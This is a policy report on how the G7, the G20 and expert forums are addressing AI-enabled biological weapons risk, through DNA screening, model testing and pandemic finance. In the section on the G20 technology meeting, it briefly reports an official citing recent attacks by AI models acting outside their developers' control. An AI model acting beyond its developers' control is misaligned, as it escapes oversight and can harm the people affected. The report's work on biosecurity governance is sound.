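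The participants recommended a shared way of assessing risks, regular reviews of new technology, and exercises based on realistic scenarios. They also wanted the Partnership to help evaluate and monitor AI models. Large AI companies already try to prevent misuse, but small start-ups may not know that their products could help someone make a weapon. To find such problems, the participants preferred more controlled testing to open hackathons, which they thought could create new dangers.

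Another proposal was to publish problems for companies to solve, as a NATO technology programme already does. For example, members could ask for software that detects when one customer splits a suspicious DNA order between several suppliers, and then pay for the best design. This would suit the Partnership because its members have budgets, and a specific problem is easier to fund than a general aim of making AI safer. But the report is a rapporteur's summary of the discussion, and its recommendations do not commit any government.

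France set different priorities when it took over the Partnership in 2026: improving how the Partnership is run, reaching new countries and possible members, and telling the public more about its achievements (G7 Global Partnership, 2026). The first includes acting on a review of the Partnership that Chatham House, a London research institute, completed in 2025. The French statement does not describe the review's findings. It mentions "emerging technologies" but not AI.

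These priorities are reasonable for a 24-year-old partnership, and better publicity could fill the gap left by projects without published results. But they suggest that the workshop's ideas on AI did not become a leading priority when the presidency changed.

### What leaders agreed at Evian

At the Evian summit of 15–17 June 2026, G7 leaders spent part of the final session with about a dozen heads of AI and technology companies. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, called this only the second time that leaders had met business representatives in a formal summit session. The first was with internet companies in 2011. He argued that no G7 leader is an expert on AI and that the executives could explain why separate rules in each country would not work. Kirton wrote this before the session ended, so the paper discusses what the meeting could achieve and does not report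 its results.

He also attributed leaders' sudden interest to Anthropic's Mythos model, which had exposed weaknesses in the computer systems that their governments, armies and companies depend on. This helps explain why cybersecurity dominated the summit's work on AI. Governments had seen what a new model could do to their software, whereas the evidence of danger in biology still came mainly from forecasts and test results.

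The French president, Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, listed nine statements that the leaders had adopted unanimously, on subjects from Ebola to drug trafficking. None of the nine was devoted to AI. The G7 leaders' statement on economic growth did give officials three tasks:

- **Finance ministers and central bank governors** were to discuss AI's risks and opportunities, including for banks, productivity and jobs.
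- **The G7's cyber expert group** was to share more information and identify good practice.
- **Cybersecurity agencies** were to talk more with the relevant G7 groups.

Neither the statement nor Macron's summary of the discussion with the companies mentions biology; his summary referred to threats to cybersecurity, societies and democracies. Members did address a biological emergency at the summit, committing more than €1 billion in emergency aid for an Ebola outbreak in central Africa. The G7 can clearly raise money quickly for such an emergency, but it has found it harder to make anyone responsible for preventing one that AI might make more likely.

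### The "trusted partners" scheme

Kirton reports that a few days before the Evian summit, President Trump signed an order barring people connected to the other G7 countries, and anyone beyond them, from America's newest AI models. Such an order would be much stricter than the voluntary testing order that The Star reported for the same month. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* describes talks at the summit about a "trusted partners" scheme, which would give chosen users outside the United States access to advanced American models.

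Such a scheme could help with biological risk by giving Britain's AI Security Institute and similar bodies the access they need to measure a model's uplift. It is better for several governments to test a dangerous model than for all of them to rely on one company's results. The scheme could also give scientists developing vaccines access to models that answer the difficult biological questions that companies often block for ordinary users.

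The difficulty is deciding whom to trust. If the scheme vets countries, a careful laboratory in Kenya could lose access while a careless one in an allied country keeps it. If it vets individual organisations, as managed access normally does, somebody has to check thousands of applicants. Vetting organisations is still better for biology, because a country's alliances are a poor guide to how well its laboratories control pathogens. Linking access for testing to commercial access would also be a mistake, since a trade dispute could then stop a foreign institute from checking a model's safety.

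Macron described a broader plan for democracies to agree on common standards for the most capable models and share information about security. He said ministers would meet in September to finalise it. On 22 September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his counterparts about setting up an AI safety organisation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

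### Where biology does appear

The clearest joint G7 text on the subject is the digital ministers' declaration of 29 May 2026 (G7, 2026). The ministers recognised that malicious actors might misuse AI to develop "chemical, biological, and radiological capabilities". They called for a "pro-innovation approach" to such risks and promised talks on making different methods of assessing AI risk easier to compare. Easier comparison would be useful for biology, where companies set their own thresholds, but the ministers did not propose a common threshold.

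They met again online on 20 October. As 春夏冬 reports, France then published a chair's statement, which does not commit the other members. In it, France repeated the warning about biological misuse, discussed precautions at every stage of a model's development, including before release, and argued that G7 members need a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents.

One option in the statement was a dedicated high-level group to connect the parts of the G7 that deal with AI, especially if a serious development moved quickly. Four G7 groups already dealt with AI by then: a digital and technology group, a group of cybersecurity agencies, a group of financial cyber experts and a diplomatic group on cyber issues. The list does not include the Non-Proliferation Directors or the Global Partnership.

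That omission could cause trouble in practice. Suppose Britain's AI Security Institute found that a new model could guide beginners through making a known biological weapon. The digital group would understand the model and the Partnership's biosecurity specialists would understand the weapon, but neither group would have an obvious way to contact the other. A high-level group would help only if it included officials who work on biological weapons.

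Some G7 members went further in November, outside the G7. Macron hosted a meeting on 9 November that produced the Paris Call, in which governments and companies promised a common framework for evaluating the most capable models. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) singles out cyber misuse and misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The governments and companies also agreed to publish their non-sensitive test results in a standard format. Their promises on reporting incidents name cyber incidents and loss of control over AI but not biological incidents, so a biological warning would have to come under "other material precursor signals of serious harm".

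The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) first listed six signatory countries, including Canada and France. A day later, Government.nl listed nine, with Japan and Britain among the additions. Germany, Italy and the United States were still missing, although Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, noted that the US Treasury secretary had taken part in the discussion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while Google and Meta did not. The text sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that it was too weak.

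The G7 foreign ministers also met in Paris on 9 and 10 November. All seven ministers, including the United States', and the EU's foreign policy chief agreed on the text of the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers' Meeting in Paris* (2026). According to Haberler's *G7 dışişleri bakanları Paris'te yapay zeka yönetişiminde güvenliğin altını çizdi* (2026), the declaration's passage on AI warns of cyberattacks and crime and calls for stronger security in AI governance. Haberler's summary does not mention biology, although a short news item could leave out a passing reference.

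### Strengths and limits

Money is the G7's greatest advantage. Macron said its members provide around 70% of official development assistance, and the Global Partnership already has working groups that can match donors with projects. The BWC will have nothing comparable until its members create the assistance mechanism. Seven governments can also agree on a text within weeks, and Kirton's research group finds that they mostly keep their promises on AI.

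The G7 also has unusual influence over AI companies, since its members can regulate most of the leading ones at home. But the United States holds much of that influence. If it refuses a common test for biological uplift, the other six members can make the test a condition for American companies to sell in their markets, but they risk losing access to the newest models.

China is the most important country outside the G7 on this issue. Its companies publish capable models that anyone can download, and it has a large biotechnology industry, so rules that apply only in the G7 would leave a substantial gap. India joined the Evian summit as a partner but has no vote on G7 decisions. The G7 can still hold talks with non-members. On 11 June, China joined G7 members and partners by video to discuss economic imbalances, which Macron called the first such meeting in over 20 years. A similar meeting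 on DNA synthesis would be less ambitious than a treaty, and it would concern a problem that suppliers in all these countries share.

The G7 presidency changes every year, which makes it hard to finish work. Canada examined weapons-related technologies in 2025, and France then concentrated on the Partnership's governance. The high-level group on AI was still just an option in October 2026. The United States will set the agenda for 2027, and the White House has already rejected new global structures to control AI.

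Synthesis screening is probably the best subject for that presidency. The new American screening policy takes full effect in October 2027, and Britain and the EU are considering laws of their own. G7 members could agree on common tests for suppliers and recognise each other's approvals, so that a company would not need to pass seven separate inspections. The Partnership could then pay for the same tests and training in countries that cannot afford them. This would extend a policy the American government already supports, without requiring it to accept international control over its AI companies.

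## What can the G20 do?

The G20 is better placed to pay for protection against disease than to write rules for AI. After COVID-19 it set up a fund that has granted $1.4 billion for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers, and some of that work would help against a biological attack as well as a natural outbreak. But the main G20 texts on health and technology from 2025 and 2026 do not connect AI with biological weapons. The United States, which holds the 2026 presidency, has also left health off the agenda.

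Few groups as small as the G20 include the United States, China, India, Russia, Brazil, South Africa and the EU. Its members produce 85% of the world's economic output, according to Health Policy Watch's *US Blocking Consensus on G20 Health Ministers’ Statement*. The G20 began as a meeting of finance ministers, who still hold their own series of talks, the finance track. Leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, oversee most other subjects, including health and digital policy. The finance ministers matter because health ministers usually need money from them to keep promises such as building better laboratories.

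The G20 has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat and relies on the previous, current and next hosts (the "troika") for continuity. Each host chooses the year's priorities, so a subject can quickly drop off the agenda if the next host isn't interested.

### How the G20 created the Pandemic Fund

In January 2021, under Italy's presidency, the G20 asked a panel of outside experts how to pay for pandemic preparedness. The panel reported in June that the world needed another $15 billion a year, and recommended a fund that would raise $10 billion a year. In October, leaders meeting in Rome created the Joint Finance-Health Task Force, which brings together officials from finance and health ministries. The task force's first job was to work out how such a fund could operate, according to WHO's *G20 Joint Finance Health Task Force (JFHTF)*. The Pandemic Fund opened at the World Bank in November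 2022, less than two years after the panel started work.

The Fund has raised much less than the panel wanted. By its pledging event in Brazil in autumn 2024, it had $982 million toward a target of $2 billion, according to Devex's *Pandemic Fund secures nearly half of its $2 billion target*. Its second round of grants, also that autumn, came to $547 million. The World Bank's *Pandemic Fund allocates second round of grants to boost pandemic preparedness* reports that this included about $129 million fast-tracked by the board for ten countries affected by mpox. The board awarded another $499.6 million to 20 projects on 12 February 2026 (Pandemic Fund, 2026). The three rounds of grants together equal about a seventh of what the panel wanted the Fund to raise in a single year.

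The Pandemic Fund (2026) reports that these grants have unlocked over $10 billion from governments and other partners. That figure counts commitments, and the partners would probably have spent some of the money anyway, so the Fund's effect is likely smaller.

Still, the Fund has kept operating after the Task Force that designed it lost political support. The third round came more than two months into the US presidency of the G20, which had stopped the Task Force's work there. The Fund has its own board at the World Bank, so it can keep making grants when the G20's host loses interest.

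### Could the Fund pay for biosecurity?

Outbreak detection is the easiest case because the Fund already pays for it. A country that can spot an unusual cluster of illness and sequence the virus benefits whether the virus came from a bat, a laboratory accident or an attacker with a biological AI tool. Governments can therefore pay for detection without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

The Fund upgrades laboratories, and it would need only a small change to improve their security. It could require each grant to cover locks, pathogen inventories and staff training. Without such conditions, new laboratories could add to the risk by creating more places that store dangerous pathogens. South Africa reconvened the G20 High Level Independent Panel in 2025, and the panel's *Closing the Deal* (2025) notes that biosecurity and biosafety are among countries' lowest scores in two widely used assessments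 of preparedness.

Synthesis screening fits the Fund least well, because its grants go to governments in low- and middle-income countries, while most large DNA suppliers are private companies in richer countries. The Fund could still pay to train regulators, or for test orders that check whether local suppliers screen. This would help most in countries where a DNA synthesis industry is just starting.

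Money is the main obstacle to all of this. Applicants in the first three rounds asked for more than six times what the Fund had available, so a grant for screening would displace another request, perhaps for disease surveillance in a country that has very little. Setting aside a tenth of a round the size of the last one would provide about $50 million for biosecurity.

The G20 High Level Independent Panel suggested a new source of money, defence and security budgets. It asked G20 members and other high- and upper-middle-income countries to spend 0.5% to 1% of these budgets on biosecurity, disease surveillance and faster vaccines. This would come to $12 billion to $25 billion a year, many times as much as the Fund has ever had. The panel admits that similar appeals over the past five years have produced little.

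Its economic case is easier to accept. It cites an estimate that future pandemics will cost the world an average of over $700 billion a year. An extra $15 billion a year would pay for itself if it cut those losses by slightly more than 2%. Because the estimate covers all kinds of pandemics, it supports spending on detection and vaccines but doesn't show how much to spend on AI-enabled risk.

### AI and biology in separate rooms

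The panel writes that AI, together with DNA synthesis and gene editing, has made pathogens easier to engineer and deliberate misuse more likely. But none of its five main recommendations concerns safeguards on AI models or DNA orders, and AI appears in them mainly as an investment opportunity. The panel is independent, so its report does not commit any government.

When G20 health ministers met in November 2025, they discussed AI only as a tool for health care and research. The *Chair’s Summary* (2025) of their meeting supports "ethical, responsible" use of AI and covers pandemics at length, but does not discuss deliberate biological threats.

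The digital track, by contrast, covers AI but not biological risk. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) argues that the G20 has treated AI as a shared project since China's 2016 presidency, with each host building on the previous host's work. That work has mostly been about access and growth. Under Brazil in 2024, digital ministers concentrated on internet connections and skills, and South Africa's AI task force worked on helping African countries develop AI. In September 2026 the G20's innovation ministers agreed on six areas of work, which range from AI in public services to supply chains but do not include biological risk (G20, 2026).

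In a statement the day before, finance ministers came slightly closer to addressing AI-enabled biological risk (G20, 2026). They called for tighter supervision of the financing of weapons of mass destruction and separately acknowledged AI's risks to banks and other sectors, but did not mention pandemics or the Task Force.

An official who wanted to raise AI-enabled biological risk at the G20 would have no obvious meeting to take it to. Health ministries handle outbreaks and digital ministries handle AI, while biological weapons usually fall to foreign and defence ministries, which play a much smaller part in the G20.

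### Why health ministers could not agree in 2025

The G20 health ministers met in Polokwane, South Africa, on 6–7 November 2025. Their officials had already negotiated a draft declaration. Dederichs and Keinhorst (2025), who work for the German health ministry, report in *Article on the G20 Health Ministers’ Meeting in Polokwane on 6–7 November* that South Africa had found compromises on many of the disputed points. Their ministry supported the text. The United States, backed by Argentina, had told the others in advance that it would not endorse any declaration. The G20 works by consensus, so South Africa published the text as a chair's statement instead.

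The disagreements were over the role of the World Health Organization (WHO), the new Pandemic Agreement, the sharing of pathogen samples and climate change. The United States had announced that it was leaving the WHO and had rejected the agreement as an attack on national sovereignty. Health Policy Watch reports that the American delegation walked out shortly after its opening statement.

Better wording would probably not have saved the declaration, because the United States was in a wider dispute with South Africa. Later that month the United States told other members that it would oppose "any G20 deliverable beyond a Chair's Statement" from the Johannesburg leaders' summit, according to the Daily Maverick, and it boycotted the summit. Neither account of the health meeting lists AI or biological weapons among the disputes, so the failure is weak evidence that members would reject a text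 on biosecurity. It does suggest that a proposal relying on the WHO would have trouble under the current US administration.

Finance ministers joined the health ministers for a second meeting, held online on 7 November. The United States had announced that it would not continue the Task Force within the G20 and would move its technical work to the World Bank. According to Dederichs and Keinhorst, Germany wanted members to be able to take part voluntarily in 2026 and bring the Task Force back later, with support from the EU, France, Japan, Canada, Britain and Australia, among others. The G20's summary of the joint meeting, also titled *Chair’s Summary* (2025), records "a range of views" on this. The World Bank promised to update the Task Force's playbook on how governments can find money in the first days of a pandemic.

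### The American presidency of 2026

The United States reduced the G20's agenda to economic growth and set up four working groups, on regulation, energy, technology and trade. President Trump refused to invite South Africa. The Lowy Institute's *The G20 under Trump* points out that excluding South Africa, the previous host, also broke the troika of previous, current and next hosts.

The US administration wants a smaller agenda, arguing that the G20 will stay relevant only if it concentrates on the economic problems that led to its creation. This argument has some support outside the administration. Stimson Center's *G20 2026* calls the forum "bloated", with more than 20 working groups and officials who spend weeks negotiating texts of little importance. But it also lists the Pandemic Fund and the Task Force among the G20's successes. Because COVID-19 did enormous economic damage, there is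 a good case for including pandemic finance on even a short economic agenda.

The narrower agenda has had mixed results. The Lowy Institute credits the presidency with agreements on energy and technology. But trade ministers disagreed about forced labour and excess industrial capacity, and finance ministers ended their April meeting without even a chair's statement, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2026).

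The G20 meeting that matters most for AI took place in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1–2 September. Before the meeting, a White House official said Washington would ask members not to create new institutions to govern AI, according to The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*, which cites a Reuters report. The ministers then adopted the Carolina Principles, a non-binding text on new technologies. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) describes the decision as unanimous, with China and Russia in favour, and says the principles call on countries to avoid new regulatory bodies for AI.

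The published text, the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), is milder and has no clause against new bodies. Ministers agreed to use existing rules for each sector where appropriate and to limit new regulation to problems that existing law cannot adequately address. They also called on members to keep national control over technology policy "while allowing for engagement in international discussions". A government could therefore sign the principles and still require DNA suppliers to screen orders, if its existing laws do not adequately address the risk.

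One of the ministers' principles is that governments should preserve and share intermediate results from discontinued research projects. This is sensible for most science, but it could cause problems in biology, where a cancelled project might include data on what makes a virus spread more easily. The principle makes an exception for security laws, but this would protect such data only in countries that have suitable laws.

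### Are new bodies needed?

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, summed up the American position in Chapel Hill: "we want more growth and innovation around the world". The principles add that existing regulators already know their sectors, and that delaying a useful technology also does harm. In medicine that harm could be large, since AI might help scientists develop a vaccine months earlier. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told reporters at the meeting that governments should regulate "practical and actual harm", not hypothetical harm.

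The Next Web adds that institutions founded now would be built around a technology that nobody understands well, and would be slow to correct. It also reports the critics' reply that a country with most of the leading AI developers has less to gain from international oversight than countries with none. Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026) similarly notes that nearly all the companies whose profits could suffer under stricter rules are American. Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission argued that AI's new threats, including recent attacks by AI models acting outside their developers' control, require governments to coordinate.

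The American argument about national regulators is persuasive for biology. Health and biosafety agencies already understand pathogens, and the new US screening policy assigns its technical work to NIST, which has existed for over a century. But Huang's rule fits biology poorly, because the first actual harm could be a pandemic. The United States doesn't follow the rule itself, since its screening policy is meant to prevent an attack that has not happened. National agencies would still need a way to share warnings about refused DNA orders with their counterparts abroad.

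### The Miami summit

G20 leaders are due to meet at Trump's golf club in Doral, near Miami, on 14–15 December 2026 and formally adopt the Carolina Principles. On 4 December, Trump said he did not expect Russia's president to come, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Gipfel in Florida* (2026). The G20 had not published a leaders' declaration by that date.

The negotiations give little reason to expect a passage on biological risk in the declaration. For *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, Patrick (2026) spoke to two delegates after a drafting session in June, who said the United States wanted the declaration to concentrate on immigration, transnational crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade". Both spoke anonymously, and one was openly hostile to the American approach, so their account may be incomplete. If terrorism stays in the text, a sentence on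 biological terrorism would at least fit the host's priorities.

### What Britain could do in 2027

Britain has promised to seek global standards for AI when it takes over the G20 presidency, but the United States may well resist them. A 2022 proposal for the G20 to found a biosecurity agency looks even less likely to win consensus. The G20 could take several smaller steps without creating a new institution.

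| Step | Who would have to agree | What it would build on |
|---|---|---|
| Run a pandemic finance exercise about a deliberate attack | Governments that volunteer, and the World Bank | The Task Force's earlier exercises and its playbook |
| Invite laboratory security and screening projects | The Pandemic Fund's board | Existing grants for laboratories |
| Publish what each country spends on biosecurity | Governments that volunteer | The panel's proposal for a yearly spending tracker |
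| Recommend the international standard for DNA screening, ISO 20688-2 | All G20 members, for an agreed text | The Carolina Principles' support for international standards |

The exercise is the best place to start. It would cost little and bring finance, health and security officials together to decide who pays for what when nobody knows whether an outbreak is natural. The recommendation on screening would have more lasting value, because China, India and Brazil would endorse the same standard as the United States and Europe, and governments could cite it when they write their own laws.

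If one member objected to a screening standard, Britain could do what the American presidency did in September 2026, when the finance ministers issued a statement even though China rejected four of its paragraphs. A footnote named China and listed the paragraphs it had rejected. A similar footnote would let most of the G20 publicly recommend the standard, and the country that refused would have to explain why.

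## What do the new expert and industry forums add?

Expert and industry forums can do technical work that diplomats have little time or training for, such as deciding which DNA sequences suppliers should flag, but they cannot make anyone use the results. IBBIS, a Swiss foundation that develops screening tools and standards, has the clearest record of adoption. At least one company uses its software, and a US government agency tests DNA suppliers partly through IBBIS. The AIxBio Global Forum and the INHR/CNAS dialogue have brought Chinese and American experts together and published advice, but it is much harder to connect either to a decision by a government or company.

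| | AIxBio Global Forum | INHR/CNAS dialogue | IBBIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit | INHR, a non-profit in the US and Geneva, with CNAS, a Washington think tank | An independent foundation that grew out of an NTI project |
| Who takes part | More than 25 members, plus working groups | Experts from 13 countries | Over 30 organisations, in its group on DNA sequences |
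| Known funders | None listed on NTI's page for the Forum | Founders Pledge | Founders Pledge, Sentinel Bio and membership fees |
| Main products | Statements, reviews of new technology, guidance | 20 recommendations to governments | Screening software, definitions and test sets |

### The AIxBio Global Forum

"AIxBio" means the overlap between AI and the life sciences. NTI started the Forum after recommending one in a report on the subject, and the first meeting took place online on 10–11 April 2024. According to NTI, participants included staff from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, experts from China, India, Nigeria, Britain and the United States, and representatives of multilateral institutions. At a later meeting, participants commented on an NTI white paper on running the Forum and suggested pilot projects to safeguard protein design tools.

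NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* lists 19 members who wanted to make their participation public. They include people from Google DeepMind, the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, Tianjin University and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in China and Singapore. Another member works for Sentinel Bio, a foundation that funds biosecurity projects.

Technical working groups do most of the detailed work and send their results to the full Forum. Nikki Teran, an NTI consultant, reported that two of them met online in autumn 2024, with more than 50 experts in total. One group discussed how biological design tools could record information about their use, so that a DNA supplier could better judge why a customer wants a sequence. It also wanted tools to check users' requests and the resulting designs for dangerous functions as well as similarity to known pathogens. The other group worked on spotting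 new risks early and on standard ways to test AI models.

The AIxBio Global Forum's best-known product is its *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, published in July 2025. Its 40 signatories include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Anjali Gopal of Anthropic, all of whom signed as individuals. They warned that AI could help less skilled attackers and let experts design pathogens more dangerous than natural ones, possibly within a few years. They said future models might design complete virus genomes. Two months later, the Arc Institute and Stanford team reported its working bacteriophage genomes.

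The signatories were much less specific about remedies, calling on governments, companies and scientists to develop safeguards together without recommending any particular one. The organisers went a little further in NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*, asking research funders to consider biosecurity when they award grants and governments to promote good practice through guidelines, regulations and financial incentives. Signatories from so many countries may have needed vague wording to agree on a statement, but that wording gives governments nothing to put into law. NTI took the statement to BWC delegates at a lunchtime event, advertised as *A Call to Action*, during the Working Group's August 2025 session.

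The Forum's 2026 reviews of new technology are more useful to a government that wants to know what has changed. NTI published two of them. The spring edition describes "steady, incremental progress" in biological AI tools, as well as coding agents that make computational biology easier for non-specialists. NTI announced that edition under a headline about accelerating capabilities that require urgent oversight. NTI argues that small advances add up, which is reasonable, but it writes the reviews and also campaigns for stronger rules.

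### What happened to the Forum's idea on managed access

The 2024 working group on design tools discussed managed access. In January 2026 NTI published a full framework for it by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello. The framework would make access stricter for riskier tools, according to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026). NTI based the framework on interviews with more than 20 experts and called on developers to implement it.

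No government, company or standards body appears to have adopted the framework by early December 2026. Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos models in a similar way, but there is no evidence that it got the idea from the Forum. The related proposal to restrict data also needs more work before a government could adopt it. Jaime Yassif of NTI calls it an open question whether controls should cover only data on human pathogens or a broader set.

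### Making test results comparable

In August 2026 NTI and Concordia AI formed another working group, for organisations in China, the EU, Britain and the United States that test AI models' biological capabilities. NTI says people may mistake differences in how testers set up an evaluation for differences between the models.

Suppose a British institute tests a model at its maximum reasoning effort, with access to biological software, and reports a score of 80%. A Chinese institute tests the same model at a lower setting without the software and reports 55%. A government that saw only the two scores might think the institutes disagreed about the model. The working group plans a reporting template that would show how each institute ran its test.

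Matching the settings would not solve everything, because tests differ in what they measure. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) distinguishes tests of what a model can do, tests of whether its safeguards block harmful requests, and studies of uplift. A model that refuses every dangerous question may still have the underlying knowledge. A low score is reassuring only if the test could have detected the ability and the testers tried hard enough to bring it out. An uplift study needs enough participants to detect a meaningful effect, and the Boston trial had too few. NTI adds that none of these tests measures biological risk directly, because the risk also depends on who the attacker is and what else they lack.

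The group also plans an exercise in which participants all use the same finding to decide whether to release a model. If their decisions differ, the organisers will try to work out whether they read the evidence differently, imagined different attackers or accept different levels of risk. Governments have to make the same distinctions when they compare companies' thresholds, so the results could be very useful to them.

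Participation is by invitation, NTI does not publish the members' names, and participants may discuss only information that is already public. They may not share exact prompts, ways around safeguards or biological protocols. These limits reduce the danger that the talks will help an attacker, and probably make it easier for Chinese and American testers to meet. But they also prevent members from comparing results on models before they are released, when a warning would be most valuable.

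### The INHR/CNAS dialogue

The INHR/Center for a New American Security (CNAS) dialogue is a track-two dialogue, in which experts from different countries talk without officially representing their governments. It is mainly about military AI, so its participants include retired generals as well as diplomats, technical specialists and people from companies. In May 2024 it convened a group on AI and biology, which met in Thailand, the United States and online. In 2025 the group also met experts in Geneva, including at the BWC, and at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

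INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) came out that December. The 20 recommendations cover only harms serious enough to have a global impact. The most practical ones ask governments to:

- name one agency as the official technical contact on AI and biology, both at home and for other governments;
- test how AI models work together with robots and other tools, not only each model separately;
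- use harmless substitutes when a laboratory test of an AI design might otherwise create something dangerous;
- require screening by DNA suppliers and makers of benchtop synthesisers;
- encourage investors to make biosecurity training a condition of funding for AI start-ups, when appropriate.

INHR makes a more cautious recommendation on open models, asking governments only to consider when limits on releasing a model's weights might be appropriate. It also suggests mandatory safeguards where competition stops companies from adopting them voluntarily, provided that governments weigh any harm to innovation.

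Fourteen organisations endorsed the text, including INHR itself, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Tianjin University's biosecurity centre and St Petersburg State University. None of them develops a leading language model. CNAS experts helped draft the text, but CNAS has a policy of not endorsing such documents. INHR says the text does not necessarily reflect every participant's views, but does not record who disagreed or about what.

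The recommendations reached BWC delegates through a side event in Geneva on 12 December 2025, where Chinese, American and Indian experts helped launch them. INHR's *Mitigating Risks from AI x Biosecurity* (2025) invited people who wanted to understand how to govern the threats and opportunities. The event fell on the last day of the Working Group's session, a poor time to seek changes to its draft.

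INHR's launch documents do not name any government that had promised to act on the recommendations. The recommendations' influence would also be hard to prove, because governments were already considering several of the same ideas. For example, governments had started negotiating a process for giving BWC members scientific advice three years before INHR asked them to consider one.

An older partnership shows that expert talks can lead to a government proposal, but not necessarily to agreement among states. Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins have worked together since 2012, with support from the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry. According to the South China Morning Post's *China and the world need to cooperate more on biosafety*, their work contributed to the Tianjin guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists that Chinese diplomats later put forward. INHR's recommendations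 cite the guidelines in a footnote on codes of conduct, as a useful example of how to discourage misuse of research without hindering its benefits. Although the guidelines had China's backing, BWC members were still arguing in August 2026 about whether to mention them in the Working Group's report.

### IBBIS

IBBIS, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, began with a group of experts that NTI and the World Economic Forum brought together to develop a common way to screen DNA orders. By 2022 NTI was planning a separate organisation to manage the resulting software, the Common Mechanism. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) lists the barriers the software's developers wanted to lower, including the cost of building screening tools and the difficulty of using them in different countries and on benchtop machines.

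In *Taking Stock of the biosecurity landscape* (Peresson, 2025), IBBIS describes how CATALOG, a company that encodes data in DNA, uses the Common Mechanism. CATALOG screens a set of short DNA pieces once and then combines them like letters of an alphabet, so it does not have to check every combination.

IBBIS also hosts the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC), which tries to settle the harder question of which sequences are dangerous. Export control lists name whole organisms, but a dangerous virus also contains harmless genes, and suppliers receive orders for fragments. The consortium's members sort sequences into those that suppliers should flag, those they can ignore and those on which experts still disagree. SBRC's *Defining Dangerous DNA with the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium* reports that members have classified over 1.1 million sequences.

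The classification has removed some of the disagreement. In *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern*, Alexanian and Beal report that common rules reduced the number of disputed test sequences by 44.3% for controlled viruses, but by 10.7% across all the test sets. The work was continuing, but a regulator that adopted the rules as they then stood would have needed to decide many cases itself.

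The clearest link to a government is with NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes monthly screening tests that started in August 2025. NIST gives a set of 1,000 sequences to IBBIS and two other organisations, MITRE and SecureDNA. Suppliers get the set from one of the three, mark each sequence "flag" or "no flag" and return their answers for scoring. NIST then receives the results without the suppliers' names.

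The score depends on 200 dangerous and 200 harmless sequences, and the other 600 are ungraded. To pass, a supplier must flag more than 95% of the dangerous sequences and correctly label more than 75% of all graded sequences. In July 2026 the median supplier flagged 96.75% of the dangerous sequences, so it missed six or seven out of 200.

These are good results, but suppliers can pass despite many false alarms. A supplier that caught 191 dangerous sequences could wrongly flag 90 of the 200 harmless ones and still pass, because it would have labelled 301 of 400 correctly. Most participants do far better, with a median accuracy of nearly 98%. Suppliers that don't take part may do much worse. In a separate 2025 exercise, NIST ordered DNA containing fragments of smallpox and related viruses, and suppliers accepted three of 12 orders without further questions, though they may have recognised NIST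 as a legitimate customer.

IBBIS is also trying to influence formal standards, but that work is at an early stage. On 17 June 2026 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) received a proposal for a third part of its DNA synthesis standard (ISO, 2026). The new part would give suppliers guidance on judging sequences by function and on orders that a customer splits up, among other things. ISO does not name the proposer, and NIST describes the new part as tentative, so it is too early to say that ISO has adopted IBBIS's work.

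The consortium says in a funding appeal that regulators have been building its standards into their own, and that it has briefed officials in the United States, Britain, Canada and the EU. Given their source, these claims need support from the regulators. According to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, the proposed act would impose screening duties and create a biosecurity advisory group to monitor risks from AI models. A briefing to the Commission does not show that the consortium shaped either provision.

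### What forums can do that treaties cannot

The new forums include AI companies, which know the most about their newest models but can attend BWC meetings only as guests. In the SBRC, they work alongside DNA suppliers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies founded in 2023. The Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, published on 31 July 2026, warns that combining AI agents with biological tools may create abilities that testers would miss if they evaluated each one separately. Seven months earlier, INHR had asked governments to test such combinations, and NTI's new working group also covers them. It is hard to tell who influenced whom, but a government that wants to require these tests can now point to support from the industry.

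The new forums let specialists work out technical details that nearly 190 governments could not negotiate by consensus, such as a list of 1.1 million DNA sequences. Specialists can also revise the list when AI tools produce sequences that older software misses.

The new forums can start work without waiting for governments to agree. NTI needed nobody's consent to call a meeting, while governments have negotiated since 2022 over whether to create the BWC's proposed science mechanism. Once started, forums are not always quick. The AIxBio Global Forum took 15 months to get from its first meeting to its statement, and INHR took 19 months from convening its group to publishing recommendations. Under the BWC draft, the science mechanism could answer a well-timed question in about a year. Work on testing can move much faster, since NIST and its partners run their screening test every month.

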